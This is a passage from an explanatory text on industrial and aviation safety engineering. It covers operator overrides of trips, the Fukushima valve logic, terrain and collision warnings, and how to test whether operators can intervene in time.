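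The timing of a bypass also matters, because plants often bypass functions during start-up, when conditions are least settled. If 5 percent of dangerous pressures occurred during those 88 hours, the overall probability for the first trip would be almost 0.06. If dangerous pressures were equally likely at any time, a substitute that worked nine times out of ten would keep the probability to about 0.011, so a good substitute can help more than halving the hours.

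### Letting operators cancel a trip

An operator who can cancel a trip may prevent a needless shutdown or cause an accident. Whether this freedom is worthwhile depends on how well operators can tell a needless trip from a necessary one and on how serious each mistake would be.

In another invented example, a group of plants has 1,000 trips, of which 950 are justified and 50 spurious. The operators cancel 40 of the spurious trips and 38 of the justified ones. Their judgement is fairly good, since they cancel 80 percent of the spurious trips and only 4 percent of the justified ones. But justified trips are so much more common that nearly half the cancellations are mistakes. Each mistaken cancellation causes a loss of 100 units, after allowing for the shutdown it avoids.

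| | If a needless shutdown costs 1 | If a needless shutdown costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cancelling 40 spurious trips | 40 | 6,000 |
| Loss from cancelling 38 justified trips | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Net result | −3,760 | +2,200 |

Letting operators cancel trips breaks even when a needless shutdown causes a loss of 95 units, nearly as much as a wrongly cancelled trip. Few process plants come close to that. An aircraft might, if a false signal shuts down a healthy engine just after take-off.

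Letting operators cancel trips can do more harm than good even when false trips are common. If half of the 1,000 trips were spurious and the operators judged them equally well, they would correctly cancel 400 and wrongly cancel 20. With needless shutdowns costing 1 unit each, they would still lose 1,600 units overall. A better solution would be to make the sensors more reliable, for example by fitting three and tripping only when two agree. In the original example, preventing 40 spurious trips would gain the same 40 units without the loss of 3,800.

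Needless shutdowns can do harm beyond the lost output, however. Each one leads to a restart, and Bayer's vessel exploded during a restart. Frequent false trips also teach operators to distrust the system. Keeping false trips rare is therefore even more important in a plant where operators cannot cancel them.

Nuclear designers restrict the cancellation of protective actions. The standard IEEE 603, which NRC regulations incorporate, requires a protective action to continue to completion once a person or the automation starts it. Operators must then deliberately reset the system. A signal that briefly returns to normal therefore cannot leave a valve half closed or stop a pump too soon.

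The rule still lets designers provide for deliberate intervention, so it would not necessarily have prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from turning down the pumps. The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear plants address the same difficulty by requiring protection systems to prevent operator actions that would make the systems less effective, without counteracting correct operator actions in an accident. Telling which actions are correct is hard because the protection system may rely on the same false data as the operator.

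### Fukushima Unit 1

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows what can happen when the automatic action is wrong. It had two isolation condensers for emergency cooling. Steam from the reactor rose through pipes to tanks of cold water, condensed there and flowed back by gravity. The condensers needed no pumps, but several valves had to be open.

The pipes ran outside the reactor's containment, so a break could have released radioactive steam. The designers had therefore added logic that closed the valves if it detected a break. They made this logic fail-safe, so it also closed the valves if it lost power.

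After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the condensers started automatically. The reactor was cooling faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators turned the condensers off and then used one intermittently. Then the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment. The Japanese government's investigation committee later explained that the detection logic lost power and signalled the valves to close, although no pipe had broken. The valves were also losing power at about the same time, so nobody knows how far the ones inside the containment closed.

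The panel lights had gone out, and senior staff believed for hours that the condensers were cooling the reactor. None of the operators on shift had used the condensers in actual operation before that day. Some lights came back at about 6:18 p.m., and the operators opened two valves. They saw steam, but it soon stopped. They feared that the condenser had run out of water, so they closed one valve and did not reopen it until 9:30 p.m. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later calculated that core damage had begun at around 7 p.m.

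The fail-safe logic was only one cause. The operators had closed a valve on the condenser they were using just before the tsunami arrived, so cooling would have stopped anyway until they reopened it. But the logic made cooling much harder to restart. It shut down a cooling system just as almost every other kind of cooling was failing, and the operators could not reach the valves inside the containment to open them by hand.

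Closing the valves was safe if a pipe had broken but dangerous if the reactor needed cooling. Leaving them open after a loss of power would also have been risky, because a broken pipe would have kept leaking. Designers therefore have to compare the two hazards before they call either position fail-safe. They might also distinguish a loss of power from evidence of a break, or give operators a separate power supply for the valves and their position indicators.

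### When fewer options give more control

The operator at Illiopolis wanted to drain water from a reactor he had just cleaned. The emergency hose gave him another option, emptying a running reactor onto the floor, which he did not want and could not tell apart from draining the clean one. If he had needed a supervisor's key, he would have had fewer options at that moment, but he would probably have found out that he was at the wrong reactor and so been more likely to do what he intended.

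Restricting an override is likely to increase operators' control over outcomes if they can seldom judge in time when to use it, a wrong override would do much more harm than a needless trip, and the automatic action is safe in every situation that can trigger it. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown and Fukushima's valve logic did not meet the last condition, so making them harder to override would not have made either plant safer.

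Often the best restriction is a condition on the override instead of a ban. Operators at reactors like Three Mile Island eventually need to turn down the emergency pumps. The control system could block this until the coolant is far enough below its boiling point, which would leave operators the choice when it is useful. But such an interlock depends on its sensors, as the hard limits on an aircraft do. If a sensor fails, operators need another way to check the measurement and a separate, secured control that lets them act on what they find.

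## Terrain warnings and other automation that widened control

A terrain warning gives a crew more control without changing their options, whereas a supervisor's key at Illiopolis might have given the operator more control by removing one. Pilots flying towards a mountain in cloud can climb whenever they like, but they have no reason to if they think the air ahead is clear. The warning alerts them to the mountain while they still have time to avoid it, and leaves them in control of the aircraft.

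Engineers developed terrain warnings to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a qualified crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Potter (2006) writes in *SE001*, a report to the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, that such accidents were the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when the team first met in the late 1990s.

### From looking down to looking ahead

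The first ground proximity warning systems date from the 1970s. They relied mainly on the radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. If that height fell too fast, the system played a spoken warning to pull up. AOPA, a pilots' association, points out that this equipment could not detect rising ground ahead of the aircraft.

A warning based on radio altimeter readings could leave little notice. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft flies level at 240 knots, 2,000 feet above a flat valley, towards a slope that rises one foot for every two feet forward. The radio altimeter reading stays constant until the aircraft passes the foot of the slope. The aircraft hits the slope about ten seconds later, and the computer needs part of that time to detect the change.

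The enhanced system, known as EGPWS or TAWS, reached airliners in the late 1990s. It takes the aircraft's position, preferably from satellite navigation, and compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the world's terrain. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), a guide from the airlines' trade association, explains that the computer continuously calculates two envelopes of space ahead of the aircraft, one that triggers a caution if terrain enters it and another that triggers a warning. Pilots can also display the surrounding terrain as a map.

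According to the aviation journalist Lopez, the basic terrain warning system gave about 15 seconds' notice and the enhanced one gives about a minute. At 240 knots, an aircraft covers four nautical miles in a minute, which may be enough for a gentle climb instead of an emergency one.

Both systems become less sensitive close to a runway, because they would otherwise sound on every landing. The older system did this whenever the aircraft was set up to land. The enhanced system has a database of runways and surrounds each with a protective floor that slopes down towards it. This keeps some protection during the approach, but only if the database includes the runway.

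### Mandates and the accident record

The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) describes how the US rules developed. The agency required the first system on large airliners in 1974 and on smaller commercial jets in 1978. It left out smaller turboprops because people thought these planes could climb away from terrain more easily. Accident studies showed that they needed the warnings too, so the FAA added turboprops with ten or more seats in 1992. In 2000 it required the enhanced system on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, with a final deadline of March 2005. The International Civil Aviation Organization set a worldwide deadline of January 2007 for larger aircraft.

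Two government studies that supported the 2000 rule examined accidents from 1985 to 1995 and found that the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of them. This estimate was based on reconstructing past accidents, and it is more optimistic than the later record, in which some crews did not respond to warnings. Even so, Potter reported in 2006 that no US-registered aircraft with the enhanced system had flown into terrain, although many had carried it for only a few years.

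IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) gives worldwide figures for commercial aircraft of at least 5,700 kg. The table groups these figures into two five-year periods.

| | 2008–2012 | 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 34 | 13 |
| Fatal accidents | 32 | 10 |
| Deaths | 738 | 154 |
| Average yearly rate per million flights | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The rate fell by almost two-thirds, but both deadlines had passed before the first period began, so the mandates alone cannot explain the fall. IATA credits the warnings with much of the long-term improvement. It also mentions better pilot training, approach lighting, ground-based altitude warnings for controllers, and approaches that guide the aircraft down a steady slope. Airlines also began routinely checking flight recordings for risky approaches, and they improved the warning equipment by installing new software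 and connecting it to satellite navigation.

The US business-aviation association NBAA (2026) credits the warning technology with a 98 percent fall in these airline accidents over two decades, but a comparison over time cannot separate the technology's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

Individual flights are better evidence that the warnings work. *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* (Bateman, 2015) describes a Boeing 737 descending in cloud towards Asahikawa, Japan, in 2010. The crew were following a controller's headings but had gone below the minimum safe altitude for those headings. After two "pull up" warnings, they climbed and passed within 655 feet of a summit. The warning helped because it did not depend on the controller or on the crew's belief about where they were.

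Don Bateman led development of these systems at Honeywell, so he had an interest in their success. But official investigators documented the Asahikawa flight, and Bateman lists crashes that the warnings did not prevent.

### Cali: the right response with the speedbrakes out

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending between mountains towards Cali, Colombia. The crew were hurrying to prepare for the approach, and one of them entered "R" into the flight management computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart marked with that letter. The computer listed 12 beacons, but not Rozo, which was in the database only under its full name. The pilot chose the first beacon on the list, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, 132 miles away.

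According to the Colombian investigation (Aeronautica Civil, *Cali Accident Report*, 2022), the aircraft then turned east and kept descending for about a minute while the pilots tried to work out where they were. They searched the computer for another beacon that was already behind them. When they turned back towards the runway, high ground was in the way.

The ground proximity system was of the older kind, and the FAA's *Boeing 757-223* notes that it functioned normally. It sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and raised the nose but left the speedbrakes extended. They had raised these wing panels earlier to descend faster. The aircraft hit the mountain near the summit, and four of the 163 people on board survived. According to Lopez, the NTSB thought the aircraft might have narrowly cleared the summit if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes.

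The crew had to remember to retract the speedbrakes, which the aircraft could have done for them. The NTSB recommended that new airliners retract speedbrakes automatically during an escape from terrain, and that the FAA consider the same change for existing ones. This step suits automation because a pilot who demands full power to escape a mountain has no use for speedbrakes. With a minute's notice, leaving them extended might not have mattered. The NTSB also asked the FAA to evaluate the enhanced warning system and require it if it worked.

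Training about an earlier crash had not prevented the accident. Three years earlier, a Thai Airways crew had flown into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to find their position with the same kind of computer. American Airlines had taught more than 95 percent of its pilots about that crash, probably including both pilots of Flight 965. Aeronautica Civil concluded that telling crews about such a hazard may not change what they do under pressure.

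### A working warning that the pilot switched off

On 9 May 2012, a new Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight flew into a mountain near Jakarta, killing all 45 people on board. Its enhanced terrain warning system had sounded cautions and warnings for 38 seconds. Bateman writes that the pilot, who was in cloud and did not know the local terrain, took them for a database error and switched the system off.

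This crew had much more notice than the crew at Cali, and the warning was correct. In two other cases on Bateman's list, both from 2010, the crew of an Airbus A321 near Islamabad also flew on for more than a minute after the first alert, and the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 at Smolensk ignored 18 seconds of warnings. Bateman's fourth case is a cargo aircraft at Birmingham, Alabama, whose alerts came only just before impact. He believes the other three crews would have survived if they had responded as trained.

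Pilots can have good reason to disbelieve a warning. IATA's *CFIT* (2016) examined nine accidents in detail and found no sign that a terrain warning system had malfunctioned in any of them. But in one, the captain may have heard warnings on the same approach before, in good weather. Other pilots said they could not fly that approach without setting off warnings, even when they were in no danger. IATA cautioned that crews who often hear needless warnings may ignore them or turn the system off.

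### Why crews climb first

Most warnings can be false even when the system is very reliable, because aircraft so rarely fly towards terrain. Suppose, with invented figures, that one approach in a million is heading for the ground and the system always detects it, while one approach in 10,000 produces a false warning. A million approaches then produce 1 real warning and 100 false ones. The chance that a given warning is real is

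1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 in 100.

Records that Honeywell collected from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and 2012 suggest a similar proportion. The largest cause of terrain alerts, at 44 percent, was a destination runway missing from the database, usually because the airline had not updated it. Only about 2 percent came from a premature descent or from flight towards terrain or an obstacle. The figures include older equipment and less urgent cautions, and IATA has not checked them independently. Still, they show that the Superjet pilot's explanation was common, though it was not safe to act on.

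A pilot who hears a warning in cloud should therefore expect it to be false and climb anyway. A needless climb uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while ignoring a real warning can kill everyone on board. Stopping to judge each warning would help only if pilots almost never made a mistake. Suppose they correctly dismissed 95 percent of false warnings but also dismissed 5 percent of real ones. Over 100 million approaches, they would avoid 9,500 needless climbs and fly 5 aircraft into the ground.

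Diagnosis also takes time, which a crew flying near a mountain may not have. By climbing first, they can investigate from a safe height. IATA's recommended drill is to apply maximum thrust, disconnect the autopilot and raise the nose almost to the point of a stall warning, then keep climbing until the danger has passed. Pilots should add a turn only if they can see the terrain or have other good evidence that turning is safer. IATA advises pilots flying at night or in cloud to respond to a caution as promptly as to a warning. In clear daylight they have more discretion, because they can check the warning by looking outside.

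Pilots keep the authority to refuse the climb, but the drill settles most of the decision in advance, when there is time to compare the consequences. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that when pilots responded to alerts, they most often did so within two seconds, whether the voice said "terrain" or "pull up". The recordings did not include the weather, so they could not show whether the crews who failed to respond had been right.

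Pilots can keep trusting a warning system even if a large share of its warnings are false, as long as each pilot hears few false ones. At one false warning per 10,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would get one about every 33 years. Pilots are more likely to lose trust when false warnings are concentrated on certain routes or at certain airports, because the same crews hear them repeatedly.

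### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation concentrates false warnings in this way. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeit ones that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. If the warning system has the wrong position for the aircraft, it may compare the flight path with mountains hundreds of miles away.

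Agence Europe's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference* cites IATA data showing that incidents of lost GPS signal rose 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. In July 2026, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* reported that interference had become even more severe, frequent and sophisticated, especially around the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic.

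EASA says that false "pull up" terrain warnings have sounded in every phase of flight from cruise to landing. In some cases, crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers. Such a climb can take them towards other aircraft and risk a collision. The aircraft also partly suppresses the traffic alerts that would warn them, because it gives terrain warnings higher priority.

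If interference raised false warnings to one approach in 100, with real threats still at one per million approaches, only about 1 warning in 10,000 would be real. A crew in cloud who could not rule out high ground would still be right to climb. But the case for climbing would be weaker, because each needless climb now carries some danger and crews may have to make many.

In 2024, a working group organised by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, warned that pilots were getting used to ignoring false terrain warnings and that some were switching off the look-ahead function. On many aircraft, switching it off leaves the older radio-altimeter warnings working, so crews lose less protection than if they turned off the whole system. But in steep terrain, they have only roughly the protection that the Cali crew had.

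Switching off the terrain warning function is a bypass and needs the same precautions as a bypass in a refinery. It is difficult to know when to turn it back on because, according to EASA, a wrong position can persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area and mislead the crew later, during the approach. A false position can also prevent a genuine warning, so the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the terrain is clear.

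EASA advises airlines to train crews to recognise interference and to plan routes with navigation aids that do not depend on satellites. It also advises crews to compare their position and time with independent sources, follow the manufacturer's instructions for the aircraft and report problems to controllers. In 2025, IATA also advised airlines to have procedures that keep the terrain system active at all times. IATA's advice conflicts with EASA's if a manufacturer advises crews to inhibit part of the system, so each airline has to settle the procedure before the flight.

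Crews can sometimes tell immediately from independent evidence that a terrain warning is false. No mountain on Earth reaches 30,000 feet, so a crew whose altimeters all show a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet does not need to climb. It is much harder to be sure that a warning is false when the aircraft is near the ground.

A lasting remedy would be equipment that rejects false positions. The plan that EASA and IATA published in June 2025 included technical work to reduce false terrain warnings, according to African Pilot. In March 2026, EASA and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, followed it with a joint action plan. Crews cannot fix the weakness themselves, so they have to compensate for it until the new equipment arrives.

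### Collision advisories and Überlingen

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) goes a step further by telling each crew which way to go to avoid another aircraft. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two are on course to collide, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. These instructions, called *resolution advisories*, work best if both crews obey.

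On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS advisories began, killing all 71 people aboard.

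Both advisories were correct, and there was enough time to follow them. German investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, which gave the Russian crew a reason to obey the controller. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

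The rule gives priority to TCAS, which has better information than the controller. TCAS updates its measurements about once a second and takes into account the advisory given to the other crew, whereas the controller at Überlingen did not know that either crew had an advisory. The rule also makes each crew's behaviour predictable to the other. Terrain warnings do not need this predictability because terrain does not move.

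Pilots have not always complied with the advisories. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described recordings from the Boston area in which only 13 percent of pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Most of the others moved in the right direction, but about a quarter moved in the opposite one. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to follow the advisory. They may often have been right, but the other crew could not rely on their judgment.

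The problem still occurred in 2014. Eurocontrol analyzed dozens of serious close calls in Europe that year and concluded that only luck had prevented two of them from ending in tragedy, partly because pilots had not responded properly, according to the aviation news site 50SKYSHADES. These were some of the worst incidents, so they don't show how often pilots comply in general. Airbus now offers an autopilot that can fly the advisory while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect it.

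### Automatic recovery in the F-16

A warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out, which can happen when a hard turn in a fighter drains blood from the brain. A disoriented pilot may also dive without knowing it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain. The US Air Force therefore added a system that takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

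The system, called Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, at about 5 g. The design requirements listed by Air Combat Command include activating only when needed to prevent a collision. According to Defence Blog, the system requires no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

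Acting at the last moment prevents many false activations. A low-flying pilot who is a minute from impact may be diving on purpose and planning to pull up, but one who has still not pulled up with a second or two left is much more likely to be unaware or unconscious. Acting late also leaves pilots free to fly low when their job requires it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force laboratory's older count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These counts depend partly on judgments about whether each pilot would have recovered unaided. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada that are less doubtful because both pilots had passed out. The laboratory also projects that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain.

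Airliners are harder to protect in this way because they cannot pull 5 g. An automatic recovery would have to begin earlier, when the crew might still have a good reason to descend. In AeroSafety World (2008), Bateman said that automatic recovery would need an extremely low rate of false activation. The designs of that time would have activated only long after the terrain warnings began. False satellite positions have since made the problem harder, because the computer could not distinguish a crew who rightly ignored a false warning from a crew who had not noticed a mountain.

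### Testing the common features

Terrain warnings, collision advisories and automatic recovery are all designed to prevent rare, fatal outcomes that nearly every pilot wants to avoid. When they succeed, they use information independent of whatever misled the crew and leave enough time for a simple response. The table compares cases on these points.

| Case | Correct information? | Enough time? | Response | Result |
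|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asahikawa, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Crew climbed | Aircraft missed the summit |
| Cali, 1995 | Yes | Barely | Crew climbed with speedbrakes out | 159 deaths |
| Superjet, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Pilot switched off the system | 45 deaths |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | Yes | One crew obeyed TCAS, the other a controller | 71 deaths |
| Warnings from spoofed positions | No | Varies | Some crews climb steeply | New risk of collision |
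| F-16 with unconscious pilot | Yes | Only for the computer | Computer pulls up | Pilot survives |

Correct information and enough time did not prevent the accidents at Überlingen and on the Superjet. Pilots also have to trust the warning more than their own explanation of it, and know which instruction has priority. Designers can help by keeping false warnings rare, but airlines and regulators have to provide the training and the rules.

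Not all of the successful systems leave the decision to the pilot. The F-16 system takes control, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, but it does so briefly, lets the pilot override it, and achieves something the pilot almost certainly wants. An unconscious pilot cannot control the aircraft, and a few seconds of automatic flight can let the pilot regain control.

That argument applies only when the goal is obvious. A crew may make the same movements when descending towards a hillside as when descending towards a runway, and a computer with the wrong position cannot distinguish the two. For an airliner, warning the crew and training them to climb is therefore still safer than letting the computer take over.

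## Testing whether an operator can exercise control

A terrain warning is useful only if the crew can still climb clear when it sounds, and airlines can check this in a simulator. Engineers can run the same kind of check at a plant that relies on its operators to step in. They list the interventions that safety depends on, compare the time each one takes with the time available, and estimate how often an operator would succeed.

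### Listing the interventions

The list should cover every human action that the hazard analysis or the procedures rely on, such as closing a valve after an alarm or flying by hand when the autopilot disconnects. Each entry should state the signal that prompts the action, who responds, the deadline and what counts as success. Boeing assumed that pilots would begin to react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. That assumption belonged on such a list, along with the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

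Some interventions are undocumented, such as the hand control of the vessel's level at the Bayer plant. In its 2012 guidance for reviewing control rooms, the NRC asks plants that replace an old system to consider how staff actually used it, including in ways its designers never intended.

### Time available and time required

The time margin for an intervention is

margin = time available − (noticing + diagnosis + action + plant response)

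Plant response is the time equipment needs to take effect, such as how long a vessel takes to cool after the operator opens a valve. In an invented example, an alarm sounds 12 minutes before a vessel would burst. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to diagnose the problem and 3 to act, and the plant takes 2 to respond, leaving 1 minute to spare. If lack of practice raises the diagnosis time to 8 minutes, the response comes 2 minutes too late. The control is still on the panel, so it belongs to the formal option set, but the operator can no longer use it in time to save the vessel.

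Engineers should measure these times on site, because an engineer who has only seen a valve on a drawing might allow three minutes to close it. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, warn that some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench.

The comparison should use the times of slow but competent operators instead of the average, as with drivers taking over from automation. Suppose the total in the example averages 11 minutes and is normally distributed across operators, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Almost a third of operators would then take longer than 12 minutes.

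According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, operators need enough time to carry out their response before conditions escalate. If the margin is too small, the plant can set the alarm to sound earlier, but an alarm set closer to normal conditions will sound more often when nothing is wrong. The plant could instead speed up the diagnosis with a better display, or the action with a remotely operated valve. If none of these is enough, the response has to be automatic.

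### The chain of success

Even with enough time, operators sometimes fail. Suppose that the operator in the example notices the alarm with probability 0.95, diagnoses the fault with probability 0.80 and takes the correct action with probability 0.90, and that the command takes effect with probability 0.98. The chance that the whole intervention works is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67

The steps are not independent, so each figure must be the chance of completing that step in time, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The result is also the figure to use for this goal in the formula for individual power.

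Improving the diagnosis step would help most. Raising the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise the overall probability from 0.67 to about 0.80, while a perfectly reliable valve would raise it only to 0.68.

### Measuring what operators know

Experimenters can get some of the figures for noticing and diagnosis from awareness probes. In the best-known method, which Endsley developed in the 1980s, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions such as whether a valve is open or how the pressure will change next, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's records. Wickens and colleagues thought the disputed nuclear study needed such a measure.

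The method depends partly on memory. An operator who cannot recall a pressure but knows exactly where to find it may score badly and still cope well. Operators can also learn from the questions what to watch, so they may score better in later freezes than in the first. Some researchers leave the displays visible and time the answers instead, which reduces the reliance on memory but gives the operator another task. With either method, a good score shows that the operator had the information, but not that they would have acted on it.

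### Failures that nobody announces

A simulator can test the whole chain at once if the instructor introduces a failure without warning. The surprise is important. In an experiment published in 2013 by Casner and two co-authors, 18 airline pilots faced three abnormal events that they practised regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the usual training format, but less appropriately and much more variably when the events came unexpectedly.

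Announced drills test whether operators can carry out a response, but show little about whether they would recognise the need for it. Unannounced failures are a better test, though people in a simulator still know that something is likely to go wrong. One remedy is to include many sessions in which nothing goes wrong, but this is expensive, and most sites have little simulator time to spare.

### Estimating errors without a test

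Analysts use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often people will make a particular error when there are too few observations to measure the rate directly. They typically start with a basic error rate for the type of task and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and time pressure.

In SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, the basic rate for a wrong diagnosis is 0.01. An analyst multiplies it by 10 if the time is barely adequate and by 2 if stress is high. Applying both factors gives 0.2, which matches the 0.80 chance of success in the example. A second analyst who considered the time adequate would apply only the factor of 2 and get 0.02.

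In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, teams of analysts predicted how licensed crews would handle several emergencies, and their estimates often differed widely. The NRC later had separate teams apply the same methods to the same scenarios, and the estimates still varied. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that human reliability assessment requires expertise and is subject to user error.

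The analysis is still useful for finding the conditions that make an error likely, and for comparing two designs if the same analyst assesses both. Its absolute figures are much weaker evidence. If an intervention is acceptable at a failure probability of 0.02 but not at 0.2, the plant should test it.

### Validating a whole control room

The NRC's guidance describes the most thorough test, called *integrated system validation*. Crews use a full simulator of the new control room, including its procedures, noise and lighting, to practice normal operation and accidents. Some tests use the smallest crew the plant may have on shift.

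Much of the guidance is meant to stop designers from making their own work look good. The people who run the validation must never have been on the design team. Participants should be people such as licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and the plant may not pick its best crews or reuse people from earlier evaluations. Participants train until their performance is stable, but not on the scenarios chosen for the test. The testers balance the scenarios and their order across crews, so that no crew gets all the easy ones.

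For each scenario, the plant defines in advance which measures decide whether the design passes. These can include the state of the plant and the time and accuracy of the operators' actions. Other measures, which may include awareness and workload, help explain a poor result. The plant has to resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before accepting the design.

The NRC also requires a written account of the test's limitations and a margin of error, since real performance may vary more than test performance. One limitation it mentions is that simulators lack conflicts between productivity and safety. A crew in a simulator loses nothing by shutting the plant down, but at Bayer, stocks were running low on the night of the explosion.

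Validation is much better at finding serious flaws than at proving that failures are rare. A single crew that cannot locate a control may be enough to reveal such a flaw.

### Credit for answering an alarm

When process plants carry out a *layer of protection analysis*, they have to estimate the probability that the operator will fail to respond. The analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If the operator really fails a third of the time, as in the example above, it would happen about once in 3,000 years.

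The usual assumption is that an operator's response fails one time in ten, and so reduces the risk by a factor of 10. HSE's *Control systems* gives this rate as typical for a well-designed system. A rate as low as one in a hundred may be achievable if the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them. Bridges and Clark are more cautious. They expect about one failure in 20 when every condition is as good as possible, and would normally round that up to one in ten.

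*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100.

The credit has to cover the sensor and alarm as well as the operator. If the sensor and alarm fail 5 percent of the time and the operator fails to respond to 10 percent of the alarms that sound, the safeguard as a whole fails about 14.5 percent of the time. If the claimed credit is more than a factor of 10, stricter rules also apply, because HSE then treats the sensor, alarm, operator and final valve together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

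The operator needs clear written instructions for responding to the alarm, training in them and enough time to carry them out. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites industry guidance that the response should be simple, obvious and always the same. These alarms should look different from the others, stay in view while active and not depend on the ordinary control system, which may have caused the problem.

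Bridges and Clark add that if a plant bases its figure on its own drills, everyone who may have to respond should do a timed drill about once a year. They assume the response will always fail if it is missing from the procedure or the initial training, or if operators don't practise it often enough. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since an experienced operator may improvise successfully, but it stops a plant from taking credit for improvisation.

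They also restrict who can count as a safeguard. If an operator's mistake starts the problem, neither that operator nor anyone else in the same workgroup, including the supervisor, normally counts. The explosion at Sterigenics, where the supervisor shared the technicians' mistake, supports this rule. An exception is possible if, for example, the alarm repeats often enough for someone to catch it in time.

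Conditions at the time can remove most of the credit a plant claims for an operator's response. Bridges and Clark estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20 and poor communication by up to 10. Multiplying their best case of 0.05 by 20 gives a failure probability of 1. These factors are rough, but they show why a figure from a rested day shift may not apply to a restart after two weeks of overtime. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot questions whether plants do enough to ensure that the response has the 90 percent chance of success they claim.

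### How small and early tests mislead

Few plants could run enough surprise tests to show statistically that their operators rarely fail. Operators with a 10 percent failure rate would still pass 28 tests in a row just over 5 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 percent therefore takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. If eight crews are tested and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent at the same confidence level.

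These calculations assume that every test is independent and equally surprising, but a crew that has just seen one failure will expect another. Bridges and Clark suggest grouping responses that involve similar actions and time limits, so that a test of one counts for all, which gives larger samples. Grouping works better for testing whether operators can carry out the action than whether they can diagnose the fault, because two faults that require the same valve may look quite different on the screen.

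Researchers sometimes test novices to get more participants. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, summarise NRC experiments on how far novices can stand in for operators. Novices had similar workloads to operators on tasks that needed only simple skills or rules, such as checking a gauge or detecting a change. The researchers had cut the number of controls on the novices' panels by 43 percent to make the difficulty comparable. In a later experiment, former operators had comparable workloads, with some differences in detail.

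People with similar workloads may still differ in their ability to handle an accident. The novices did not have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, which is the weakest step in the example above and the one where experience should help most. Tests with novices are therefore suitable for comparing two gauge displays, but their results cannot be used to estimate the 0.80 for diagnosis.

Watkins and colleagues also report two newer experiments on simulated emergency procedures. In the first, the automation either waited for the participant's consent or acted largely on its own, though the participant could intervene. The more independent automation made some responses faster but did not consistently reduce workload, and sometimes increased the time pressure participants felt. Each participant worked with two researchers who followed a script, so the results are weak evidence of how a real crew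 coordinates.

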